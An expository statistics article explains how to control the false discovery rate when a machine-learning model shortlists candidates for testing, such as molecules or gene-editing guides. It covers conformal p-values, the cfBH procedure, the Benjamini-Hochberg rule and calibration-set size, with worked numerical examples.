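# Controlling the false discovery rate when a machine-learning model chooses the candidates

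## Selecting candidates with a model, and what a false discovery rate promises

Organisations use machine-learning models to pick a few cases out of many for a closer, more expensive look. A pharmaceutical company may have a library of thousands of molecules but the laboratory capacity to test only a small part of it. A model trained on molecules of known activity scores every untested molecule, and the laboratory tests those with the highest scores. Recruiters screen job applications in a similar way. Some of the picks turn out to be wrong, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is their average share of the shortlist. Statisticians have developed procedures that keep this rate below a level the user sets in advance, even when the model is poor.

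Even with a good ranking, a laboratory still has to decide where the shortlist should end. If a model ranks all 100 active molecules in a library above all the inactive ones, a laboratory that tests the top 500 will still find 400 inactive molecules. For this reason, *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a paper on molecular screening, notes that accurate rankings alone do not guarantee FDR control.

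The running example comes from *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022), which uses an HIV screening dataset of 41,127 molecules, about 3% of them active. Jin and Candès split the data at random, trained a small neural network on 60% of it, used 20% to calibrate the selection, and treated the remaining 20%, about 8,200 molecules, as if untested.

### The basic quantities

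A candidate is a new case that the model scores and whose outcome is still unknown. The outcome of candidate $j$ is $Y_j$, for example how strongly a molecule binds to its target. A candidate is good if $Y_j > c$ and bad if $Y_j \le c$, where $c$ is the outcome cut-off. In the HIV data the outcome is either 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), so $c = 0.5$ works. With a continuous measurement, the user has to choose $c$. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery* that different chemists use slightly different activity cut-offs for the same task.

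The null share is the proportion of bad outcomes among all candidates before any selection. It is about 97% in the HIV data, so about 97% of the candidates on a randomly drawn shortlist would have bad outcomes.

A false discovery is a selected candidate whose outcome is bad. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of false discoveries on one particular shortlist. If $R$ is the set of selected candidates and $|R|$ its size, then

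$$\text{FDP} = \frac{\text{number of } j \text{ in } R \text{ with } Y_j \le c}{\max(1, |R|)}.$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero when the shortlist is empty. A shortlist of 40 molecules, 6 of them inactive, has an FDP of 15%. In classification terms, the FDP is one minus precision.

The FDR is the expected value of the FDP, that is, its average over repetitions of the whole procedure with fresh data each time. The target level $\alpha$ is the FDR that the user agrees to tolerate; some papers write $q$. Keeping the FDR low is easy on its own, since a procedure that never selects anything has an FDR of zero. The second quantity to watch is therefore power, the expected share of all good candidates that reach the shortlist:

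$$\text{Power} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of } j \text{ in } R \text{ with } Y_j > c}{\max(1, \text{number of } j \text{ with } Y_j > c)}\right].$$

A procedure needs cases with known outcomes to draw conclusions about candidates whose outcomes are unknown. It compares the $m$ candidates with a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that were not used to train the model. Training cases are unsuitable because the model has already been fitted to them, so its scores on them make it look more accurate than it is.

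The comparison is fair only if the calibration cases and candidates are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them all together would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are molecules that a laboratory draws at random from a fixed library without putting them back, although these are not independent. Exchangeability fails if chemists chose the calibration molecules because they looked promising and the candidates are what remained.

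### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule

A p-value measures how surprising the evidence would be if an uninteresting hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, were true. For candidate $j$, the null hypothesis is that its outcome is bad. A p-value is valid in the classical sense if, for every number $t$ between 0 and 1, it is at or below $t$ with probability at most $t$ when the null hypothesis is true. A bad candidate then has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less.

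In a library of 8,000 molecules, 97% of them inactive, selecting every molecule with a p-value up to 0.05 could admit about 390 inactive ones, more than the 240 active molecules in the whole library. The p-value limit therefore has to account for both the number of candidates and the number it admits.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced the FDR as an error criterion and supplied a rule that controls it. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and call them $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(m)}$. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the second smallest with $2\alpha/m$, and so on up to $\alpha$ itself. Find the largest $k$ whose p-value meets its limit,

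$$k^* = \max\left\{k : p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}\right\},$$

and select the $k^*$ candidates with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, the shortlist is empty.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the rule with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments after a heart attack. The investigators had made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. The table below compares the first six p-values with the rule's limits at $\alpha = 0.05$. The last column gives the fixed limit of the older Bonferroni correction, $\alpha/m$.

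| k | k-th smallest p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 0.0033 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | 0.0033 |

None of the nine larger p-values meets its limit either, so $k^* = 4$. The Bonferroni correction would have excluded the fourth comparison, which is for mortality.

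Because of the word "largest" in the rule, it can select a candidate whose p-value misses its own limit. If the fifth and sixth p-values had been 0.0190 and 0.0195, the fifth would still have missed its limit of 0.0167, but the sixth would have met its limit of 0.0200, so the rule would have selected all six.

The limits follow from an estimate of the share of selected candidates that are false discoveries. If a user selects every candidate with a p-value up to $t$, the expected number of false discoveries is at most $mt$. Dividing $mt$ by the number selected gives a cautious estimate of that share. When $t$ equals the $k$-th smallest p-value, the number selected is $k$ and the estimate is $m\,p_{(k)}/k$. Requiring this to be at most $\alpha$ gives the condition $p_{(k)} \le \alpha k/m$. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their rule makes the shortlist as long as possible subject to that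 constraint.

An estimate computed after looking at the data is not a guarantee, so the guarantee needed a separate proof. That proof shows that for independent p-values, the FDR is at most $\alpha$ times the proportion of true null hypotheses, and so never above $\alpha$. Conformal p-values, which are computed by ranking each candidate against the calibration set, are not independent because every candidate is compared with the same calibration cases. Later proofs extended the result to conformal p-values.

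### When the share of errors is the right thing to limit

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 paper used drug screening as one of its examples. It argued that a screener wants as many discoveries as possible, but that too large a fraction of false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. If every shortlisted molecule costs about the same to test, the FDP is the fraction of the testing budget spent on false leads. Ten false leads are therefore tolerable in a shortlist of 100, but not in a shortlist of 12. Jin and Candès use the same equal-cost condition to justify counting errors.

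The older criterion is the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false discovery. It is suitable when one mistake can invalidate the whole conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of comparing several new treatments with a standard one, then choosing a single treatment from those that appear better. In a molecular screen, however, an inactive molecule on the list does not cast doubt on the active ones. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring the FDR in large-scale screening, where the aim is to find a promising subset, which doesn't require avoiding every false selection.

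Counting errors works less well when some errors are worse than others. One false lead may waste a week in the laboratory and another a year of development. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) replaces the count of errors with a loss between 0 and 1 for each selected case and controls the average loss per selected case. The FDR is the special case in which every error has a loss of 1 and every correct pick has a loss of 0. The paper also covers control of the expected total loss, for users whose loss budget stays the same however short the shortlist is.

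The FDR also doesn't count the good candidates that the procedure misses, which may be the greater worry in medicine. Jin and Candès suggest reversing the selection when a hospital uses predictions to set aside low-risk patients. The "selected" cases are then the patients who receive no further examination, and a false discovery is a high-risk patient among them.

Even where costs are equal, controlling the FDR limits only the average FDP over repetitions of the procedure. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) stress in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the FDP of a particular shortlist may be well above the FDR. A procedure that returned only true discoveries nine times out of ten and only false ones the tenth time would have an FDR of 10%. Empty lists count as zeros in the average, so if half of all repetitions return nothing, the other half can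 average 20% false discoveries and the FDR is still 10%.

Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure can, in general, control the false discovery rate among non-empty lists alone, because if every candidate is bad, any non-empty list is entirely wrong.

The user also has to fix $\alpha$ before seeing the result. Song and colleagues point out that someone who tries 5%, finds too few discoveries and moves to 10% no longer has the guarantee at either level. Their method gives upper bounds on the FDP that, with a stated probability, hold for all p-value limits at once, so the user can choose a limit after seeing the results.

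### Why a reliable prediction is not a reliable pick

Many models already come with a statement of uncertainty, which could be used to build the shortlist. Conformal prediction is a standard way to produce one. For each candidate, it returns a prediction set, a set of outcomes that are plausible given the calibration data. Under exchangeability, the set contains the true outcome with a probability the user chooses, say 90%, however bad the model is. This property is called marginal coverage because the 90% is an average over all candidates, so it may not hold among those shortlisted.

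A molecule's prediction set may contain "active", "inactive", both or neither. With 90% coverage, a chemist might shortlist every molecule whose set contains only "active" and expect about 10% of them to be inactive. Jin and Candès tried this on the HIV data over 100 random splits. The prediction sets had almost exactly the intended coverage, but about 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were inactive at 99% coverage.

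Simple arithmetic explains most of this. The prediction sets in the demonstration contained either "active" alone or both outcomes. A set with both outcomes cannot be wrong, so every error was an inactive molecule labelled "active", which the chemist would have picked. At 90% coverage, these errors are 10% of all molecules, while only 3% are active. Even if the shortlist included every active molecule, the share of false picks would be 10/(10 + 3), or 77%. At 99% coverage, the same calculation gives 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and the real figure is higher because the model misses some active molecules. The average coverage still holds because most molecules have sets with both outcomes.

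Raising the coverage further would eventually reduce the error, but the chemist cannot tell from the coverage level alone how far to raise it. That depends on the null share, how well the model separates the two groups, and details of the method. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) measured how often prediction sets missed the true outcome for the candidates with the highest and lowest predictions in the same HIV dataset. With one common way of scoring how well an outcome fits the model, the sets missed too rarely for the highest predictions and too often for the lowest. With a simpler score the pattern reversed, so no fixed safety margin would correct the error in both cases.

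Jin and Ren trace the problem to exchangeability. A candidate is comparable with every calibration case before selection, but once someone has picked it because its prediction stood out, it is comparable only with calibration cases that would have stood out in the same way. Coverage that held separately for every possible set of molecular features would survive a selection based on those features, but no method can provide it with intervals of finite length without assumptions about the data's distribution. Jin and Ren instead recompute the prediction set for each picked candidate, using only the calibration cases that would have led to the same selection. This gives a valid range for a molecule already on the list, while the Benjamini-Hochberg rule determines which molecules belong there at a given FDR.

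### Why Bonferroni correction finds almost nothing

Bonferroni correction, an older method, divides the error allowance $\alpha$ equally among the $m$ candidates and selects only those with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. The expected number of false discoveries is then at most $m \times \alpha/m = \alpha$, so the probability of any false discovery is also at most $\alpha$. Since the FDP is zero when there are no false discoveries and never exceeds one, the FDR is at most $\alpha$ too. These bounds hold however the p-values depend on each other.

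With thousands of candidates, the Bonferroni limit becomes tiny. For the roughly 8,200 test molecules in the HIV data and a target level of 10%, it is about 0.000012, or one in 82,000. The calibration set also holds about 8,200 molecules, so ranking a test molecule against it cannot give a p-value much below one in 8,200. Even a molecule that outscored the entire calibration set would ordinarily not be selected. To compare Bonferroni with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, Jin and Candès had to cut the test set to 1,000 molecules. On that subset, at target levels from 11% to 30%, Benjamini-Hochberg kept the FDR close to the target and had much higher power. In their simulations, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 10%, Bonferroni's FDR was always close to zero, and they report that the method "nearly has no power".

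Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations show the gap on a smaller scale. With four hypotheses, half truly null, Bonferroni found 62% of the real effects and their rule found 70%. In a configuration with 32 hypotheses, all real effects of varying strength, Bonferroni found 42% and their rule found 65%.

A more refined correction than Bonferroni would recover little of the power lost by the family-wise approach, because almost all of that loss comes from requiring a list without a single error. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that as the calibration set grows, the errors on different candidates become nearly independent, so the probability that prediction sets with 90% coverage are correct for all $m$ candidates is close to $0.9^m$. For 100 candidates, that is less than one in 30,000. To have a 90% chance of no error among 1,000 candidates, each candidate needs an error level of about 0.000105,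 and Bonferroni already allows 0.0001.

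## From model scores to p-values to a shortlist

### The plug-in rule

Many classification models output a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability of a good outcome. If these probabilities are correct, a user can control the FDR without computing any p-values. The plug-in rule ranks the candidates by predicted probability and keeps adding the next one while the mean predicted error of the list is at most $\alpha$. If $\hat e_{(1)} \le \dots \le \hat e_{(m)}$ are the sorted predicted error probabilities, the length of the shortlist is

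$$k^* = \max\left\{k : \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat e_{(i)} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

Suppose five candidates have predicted probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.75. Their predicted errors average 0.094, so at a target level of 10% the rule selects all five. A fixed cut-off of 0.90 would select only three. *False membership rate control in mixture models* (2022), which applies the rule to clustering, notes that it generally gives a much broader selection than such a cut-off, because very safe picks offset riskier ones in the average.

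The rule selects candidates by their features alone, so selection does not change a candidate's chance of a bad outcome given those features. The expected FDP of a list is therefore the mean of its candidates' true error probabilities. If the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, that mean is at most $\alpha$.

For independent candidates, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the predictions are calibrated. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (Wadekar and Soloff, 2026) defines calibration for hypothesis tests. Among all tests with an error score of 0.1, the null hypothesis is true 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other score. A model that is right on average but overconfident about its top candidates, the ones that reach the shortlist, does not meet this condition.

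Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to 100 candidates whose true probability of a good outcome is 0.80. At a target level of 5%, the plug-in rule selects all of them. The user expects 5 false discoveries and gets 20 on average. The user can't detect the problem from the candidates' data because their outcomes are unknown. A larger pool would not reduce the error rate.

Theory for the plug-in rule usually starts from the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Error rate control for classification rules in multiclass mixture models* (2021) therefore evaluates its version of the rule with both true and estimated probabilities. Wadekar and Soloff analyzed about 27,000 test results from 18 psychology and neuroscience journals and found severe miscalibration in the q-value, a popular FDR-based measure attached to each result. These were hypothesis tests, not model predictions,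 but reading the q-values as error probabilities would have misled a reader in the same way as trusting miscalibrated model scores.

### cfBH step by step

Conformal selection uses the model's probabilities only as scores. It counts how often labelled cases with bad outcomes scored at least as well as the candidate. Jin and Candès introduced the first such algorithm, cfBH, which has five steps.

1. Split the labelled data. Train the model on one part and keep the other part, with $n$ cases, as the calibration set. Fix $c$ and $\alpha$ without looking at the calibration set.
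2. Choose a nonconformity score $V(x, y)$, a function that measures how large an outcome $y$ is compared with what the model predicts from the features $x$. It must never decrease as $y$ increases. A simple choice is the residual $V(x,y) = y - \hat\mu(x)$, where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the model's score.
3. Compute $V_i = V(X_i, Y_i)$ for every calibration case. For each candidate, whose outcome is unknown, use the outcome cut-off in its place: $\hat V_j = V(X_j, c)$.
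4. Turn each $\hat V_j$ into a conformal p-value by ranking it among the $V_i$.
5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule at level $\alpha$ to the $m$ p-values.

The p-value in the fourth step is

$$p_j = \frac{\#\{i : V_i < \hat V_j\} + U_j\left(1 + \#\{i : V_i = \hat V_j\}\right)}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts calibration cases and $U_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each candidate. The random number breaks ties. The added 1 stands for the candidate itself, which is one of the $n+1$ cases in the ranking. A version without randomness sets $U_j = 1$. It counts every tie against the candidate, so its p-values are never smaller than the randomised ones.

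With the residual score, a molecule with a predicted binding strength of 7.2 and an outcome cut-off of 6 has $\hat V_j = 6 - 7.2 = -1.2$. The molecule is bad only if the model has overestimated its binding strength by at least 1.2. The p-value is roughly the share of calibration molecules whose binding strength the model overestimated by more than 1.2. If there are 40 such molecules among 999, the p-value lies between 0.040 and 0.041.

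Jin and Candès also point out that, apart from tie-breaking, the p-value is the smallest error level at which a one-sided conformal prediction interval for the outcome lies entirely above $c$. cfBH thus uses the data to set the confidence level that a candidate must reach, whereas the chemist in the earlier HIV demonstration had to guess one.

### The clipped score and its cut-off

If the same outcome cut-off applies to every candidate, Jin and Candès recommend what they call a clipped score,

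$$V(x,y) = M \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y > c\} - \hat\mu(x).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y > c\}$ equals 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. $M$ is a constant more than twice the absolute value of any model score. It places every good calibration case above every candidate in the ranking, so good cases never add to the count in the numerator of a p-value, though they still count towards $n$ in the denominator.

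Let $B(t)$ be the number of bad calibration cases with a model score of at least $t$, and $N(t)$ the number of candidates with a score of at least $t$. Without random tie-breaking, a candidate with model score $t$ has the p-value $(1 + B(t))/(n+1)$. The Benjamini-Hochberg condition $m\,p_{(k)}/k \le \alpha$ then becomes

$$\frac{m\,(1 + B(t))}{(n+1)\,N(t)} \le \alpha.$$

The procedure takes the lowest candidate score $t$ that satisfies this inequality as the score cut-off and selects every candidate with a score of at least $t$. The left-hand side is the Benjamini-Hochberg estimate of the FDP, with $m(1 + B(t))/(n+1)$ as the expected number of false discoveries. The 1 added to $B(t)$ makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. Without it, the estimate would be zero for any list of candidates that outscored all the bad calibration cases, even if there were very few such cases.

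*Controlling FSR in Selective Classification* (2023) uses the same formula for models that choose among several classes. In that setting, $B(t)$ is the number of calibration cases that the model misclassified with a top-class score of at least $t$, and the user leaves low-scoring cases unclassified.

The overconfident model from the plug-in example is much less harmful here. Suppose it gives its highest score, 0.95, to 100 of 999 calibration cases and to 100 of 1,000 candidates, and 20 of those 100 calibration cases are bad. The estimated FDP for the 100 candidates is $1000 \times 21/(1000 \times 100)$, or 21%, which is too high for a target level of 5%.

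$B(t)$ and $N(t)$ depend only on the order of the model scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling of the model's output leaves the shortlist unchanged. Recalibrating the probabilities in this way can fix the plug-in rule but does not help cfBH with the clipped score, which can improve only if the model ranks the cases better. With the residual score, rescaling can change the shortlist, because that score depends on the size of the gap between prediction and outcome.

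### A worked example with ten candidates

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases, seven good and twelve bad. The bad cases have model scores of 0.82, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The scores of the good cases do not affect the calculation. The table shows the calculation for ten candidates, using the clipped score without random tie-breaking. The last column is the estimated FDP of a list that ends with that row's candidate.

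| Rank | Candidate's score | Bad calibration cases above it | p-value | Estimated FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.05 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.10 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.52 | 2 | 0.15 | 21.4% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.35 | 43.8% |
| 9 | 0.21 | 8 | 0.45 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 11 | 0.60 | 60.0% |

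At $\alpha = 0.3$, the longest list with an estimate of at most 30% has seven candidates, so the score cut-off is 0.52. The eighth candidate scores 0.33, and including it would more than double the estimate because four bad calibration cases score between 0.33 and 0.52.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortlist is empty because no list has an estimate below 12.5%. The first four candidates outscore every bad calibration case, so the estimate falls from 50% to 12.5% as each one joins the list. It would fall to 10% if the fifth also outscored them all, but the fifth scores 0.77, below the bad case at 0.82, and the estimate rises to 20%.

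At $\alpha = 0.125$, the list of four just qualifies. The shortlist next grows at $\alpha = 0.167$, from four candidates to six. It never contains exactly five, because the sixth candidate has no more bad cases above it than the fifth. Adding the sixth therefore lowers the estimated false discovery rate, so any target level that admits five candidates also admits six.

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the procedure selects all ten candidates, even the one with a score of 0.08. Twelve of the 19 calibration cases are bad, so the estimated error rate for the whole pool is close to 60%, and a user who tolerates that rate doesn't need to exclude any candidates.

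If the user reads the same ten candidates' scores as probabilities, the plug-in rule selects four candidates at $\alpha = 0.1$ and eight at $\alpha = 0.3$. Squaring every score preserves the ranking but reduces the plug-in rule's selections at $\alpha = 0.3$ from eight to five, while cfBH still selects seven.

### Why the guarantee holds

In conformal selection, whether a candidate's null hypothesis is true is a random event that depends on the same features as the p-value, whereas the null hypothesis in a classical test is a fixed statement about a population. The p-values can therefore be invalid in the classical sense.

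With the clipped score, a large calibration set and no ties, the p-value is close to the share of all cases that are bad and outscore the candidate. This can't exceed the null share, which is the share of all cases that are bad. The p-values of bad candidates are spread evenly between 0 and the null share, so if half of all cases are bad, a bad candidate gets a p-value of 0.05 or less about 10% of the time.

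Jin and Candès give an example in which half of the outcomes are bad and the model ranks candidates in the wrong direction. The outcome is $Y = -X + \varepsilon$, with $X$ and $\varepsilon$ independent standard normal variables, while the model predicts $X$. They report that a bad candidate has a more than 9% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. This figure follows from their limiting p-value of $\Phi(-X)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The residual score they print would give $\Phi(-X/\sqrt{5})$ and a much smaller probability, but the clipped score on the same data gives the 10% derived above.

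cfBH relies on a different property, which includes the randomness of the outcome:

$$\mathbb{P}(p_j \le t \text{ and } Y_j \le c) \le t.$$

If half of the candidates are bad, and a bad candidate has a 10% chance of getting a p-value of at most 0.05, then the chance that a candidate is bad and also gets such a p-value is 5%.

To prove this property, Jin and Candès compare $p_j$ with an oracle p-value $p_j^*$, which replaces $c$ with the candidate's true outcome $Y_j$. Nobody can compute $p_j^*$ in practice, but the proof only needs its distribution. The candidate with its true outcome is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, and with random tie-breaking $p_j^*$ is uniform between 0 and 1. If the candidate is bad, $Y_j \le c$, and because $V$ never decreases in the outcome, $p_j^* \le p_j$. A bad candidate with $p_j \le t$ must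 also have $p_j^* \le t$, so the probability that a candidate is bad and has $p_j \le t$ is at most $t$. For a good candidate, $p_j$ may be smaller than $p_j^*$, but selecting a good candidate is not an error.

This is enough for a single candidate, but when there are many, they all share the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring bad cases, every candidate looks better than it should.

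Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, had already studied this dependence in a related problem. They start from a reference set of ordinary cases, or inliers, such as legitimate financial transactions, and look for outliers among new cases. A false discovery is an inlier reported as an outlier. Each new case gets a p-value from its rank among the inliers in the calibration set. This p-value depends only on the new case's features, so no outcome is missing. The outliers may come from any distribution. cfBH instead uses both good and bad calibration cases and assumes they come from the same population as the candidates.

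Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of two inliers have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$ when the scores are continuous, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. This correlation is small, but its effect adds up over many cases. Fisher's combination test, which pools all the p-values to check whether there are any outliers, assumes independence. With a nominal error rate of 5% and three times as many new cases as calibration cases, its actual error rate approaches 20.5% as both numbers grow.

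The Benjamini-Hochberg rule still controls the false discovery rate because the dependence among the p-values is positive. Specifically, the p-values satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* defines this to mean that a larger value of one null p-value never lowers the probability that the p-values as a whole fall in a region of large values. When an unlucky calibration set makes one bad candidate look good, it tends to make others look good too, so the shortlist is longer and each false discovery is a smaller share of it.

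Jin and Candès turn this into a bound by taking the candidates one at a time. The FDR is a sum over candidates,

$$\text{FDR} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{j \in R,\; Y_j \le c\}}{\max(1, |R|)}\right].$$

Suppose candidate $j$ is bad and on the shortlist. Replace $p_j$ with the oracle p-value $p_j^*$ and leave all other p-values alone. Since $p_j^* \le p_j$, candidate $j$ stays on the list, and lowering the p-value of a candidate that the rule has already selected does not change which others it selects. If $R_j^*$ is the list after the replacement, the contribution of candidate $j$ is at most

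$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_j^* \le \alpha |R_j^*|/m\}}{\max(1, |R_j^*|)}\right] \le \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

The oracle p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$ with probability $\alpha k/m$, so if the list always had length $k$, dividing by $k$ would give a contribution of $\alpha/m$. The length varies with the p-values, but the PRDS property ensures that this variation cannot push the contribution above $\alpha/m$. The $m$ contributions therefore add up to at most $\alpha$.

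This proof assumes independent draws from one population. Jin and Candès give a second proof that does not use PRDS, for exchangeable data without ties. Both proofs require the calibration cases to resemble the candidates, which is often doubtful when the candidates are newer.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues point out that a practitioner usually has only one such set and keeps using it, so an unlucky set can make the p-values systematically too small. They construct larger p-values that are valid for a given calibration set with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. In their experiments, this stronger guarantee sometimes reduced power.

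### How many calibration cases a shortlist needs

Without random tie-breaking, no conformal p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, and a list of $k$ candidates needs p-values of at most $\alpha k/m$. Combining the two gives $1/(n+1) \le \alpha k/m$, so every non-empty shortlist must satisfy

$$k \ge \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

In the ten-candidate example, the minimum size of a non-empty list at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $10/(0.1 \times 20) = 5$, but only four candidates outscored all the bad calibration cases. The minimum falls to four at $\alpha = 0.125$ and rises to ten, the entire pool, at $\alpha = 0.05$. At any lower level, the list must be empty. For the HIV data, where the calibration set is as large as the pool, the minimum at $\alpha = 0.1$ is ten molecules, which is not very restrictive.

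Dividing by $m$ shows that a shortlist must contain at least a fraction $1/(\alpha(n+1))$ of the pool. Screening more candidates doesn't lower this minimum fraction. A user can select a single candidate only with $n \ge m/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases.

Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026), in *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, encountered this limit in gene editing. They wanted to select guide RNAs, the molecules that direct the Cas9 enzyme to a site in the genome, while limiting the share that cause too many cuts elsewhere. Selecting one guide from a pool of 2,000 at a target level of 10% would require 19,999 calibration guides with laboratory measurements, but the public dataset they used contains ten.

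When they split those ten guides into calibration and test cases, the shortlist was empty in at least 96.7% of splits at both the 10% and 20% target levels. No split had more than seven calibration guides, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/8. Because 1/8 is greater than 10%, no candidate could be selected at the 10% target level, however good the model was.

The dataset also shows why $n$ must count distinct cases. It lists the ten guides under 80 different text strings, because each guide appears in several notations. A user who counted the strings would overestimate the size of the calibration set eightfold, and copies of a guide could end up in both the calibration set and the candidate pool.

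Meeting the minimum doesn't ensure a useful shortlist. In Malekpouri and Lotfi's simulations, which were based on the measured guides, power at a target level of 10% reached one half only when there were about 200 calibration guides and the model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true ranking.

The minimum is especially restrictive when good candidates are rare. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* analyses a variant that uses only the bad calibration cases, so their number replaces $n$ in the formula. With 199 bad calibration cases, 2,000 candidates and a target level of 10%, this variant selects either no candidates or at least 100. If the pool contains only 40 good candidates, at least 60% of any non-empty list is bad. The FDR can then stay below 10% only if the list is usually empty, and the paper's bound limits the chance of a non-empty list, and hence the power,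 to about 16%. If 1% of a very large pool is good, even a model that separates good from bad perfectly needs at least 900 bad calibration cases for its power to approach one.

Random tie-breaking removes the hard minimum, so a candidate that outscores all calibration cases can get a p-value anywhere between 0 and $1/(n+1)$. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, derive the probability that, for given scores, the random numbers produce a non-empty list. In the ten-candidate example, their formulas give about 81% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the version without randomness always returns an empty list, and 40% at $\alpha = 0.05$. Anyone comparing two runs of cfBH should therefore check which version each one used.

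The drawback is that selection now depends partly on chance. Among the four top candidates in the example, the one scoring 0.86 may get a more favourable random number than the one scoring 0.95. Deng and Fu show that correcting this by sorting the random numbers, so that the highest scores get the smallest ones, destroys the guarantee, because a bad candidate with an extreme score then always receives the most favourable number. They simulated 19 calibration cases and 1,000 candidates, half of them bad, at a target level of 5%. Independent random numbers gave an FDR of 2.5%, while sorted ones gave 30.6%. Both versions selected the same number of candidates.

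Even when the random numbers are independent, they add no information about how high bad cases can score. In a simulation by Deng and Fu with 50 calibration cases, randomisation raised the chance of detecting a single real effect at the 5% level from 37% to 42%. A test using the true distribution of bad cases' scores had a 44% chance. With 500 calibration cases, randomisation made almost no difference. They conclude that randomisation generally can't replace a larger calibration set.

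## Choosing the score and the model for power

In conformal selection, the calibration step limits the false discovery rate (FDR), and the model's ranking determines how many good candidates the user finds within that limit. Jin and Candès ran the procedure with gradient boosting, random forests and support vector machines. In one of their simulated settings, the realised FDR was similar for all three, but the power differed greatly. Gradient boosting had the highest power in most settings, while support vector machines did best in two settings where the noise varied strongly with the features.

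### Residual score, clipped score, or bad cases only

For a given model, power also depends on which calibration cases count against a candidate. In the earlier example, where the candidate molecule has a predicted binding strength of 7.2 and the cut-off is 6, every calibration molecule that the model overestimated by more than 1.2 raises the residual-score p-value. One such molecule might have a prediction of 9.0 and a measured strength of 7.5. It is good, so selecting it would not have been an error. Another might be bad, with a measured strength of 3.0, but have a prediction of only 5.0, so the model ranks it far below the candidate.

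The clipped score ignores both molecules and counts only bad cases that the model ranks at least as high as the candidate. The residual score also counts each of these cases, because the model must have overestimated each one by at least 1.2. For the same model, the clipped p-value is therefore never larger than the residual one, and apart from random tie-breaking, the clipped shortlist contains every candidate on the residual shortlist.

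This is why the clipped score uses all of the allowed error. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule stops when its estimate of the FDP reaches $\alpha$, and the residual score inflates that estimate by counting cases that would not have been false discoveries. With the clipped score, the estimate approaches the true FDP as the calibration set and the pool grow. Jin and Candès show that the FDR then approaches $\alpha$, provided that $\alpha$ is below the null share and a mild technical condition holds.

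A third option is to rank candidates against the bad calibration cases alone. If $n_0$ of the $n$ calibration cases are bad, each p-value is $(n+1)/(n_0+1)$ times the clipped one. This method assumes that every candidate is bad, and it keeps the FDR to at most $\alpha$ times the share of bad candidates in the pool. If half the pool is bad, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ gives an FDR of at most 5%. In the ten-candidate example, 12 of the 19 calibration cases are bad, so the p-values grow by a factor of 20/13. The shortlist shrinks from seven candidates to six at $\alpha = 0.3$, and from six to none at $\alpha = 0.167$. In return, the guarantee holds for any fixed set of bad candidates in the pool, whereas the clipped score's guarantee averages over which candidates turn out to be bad.

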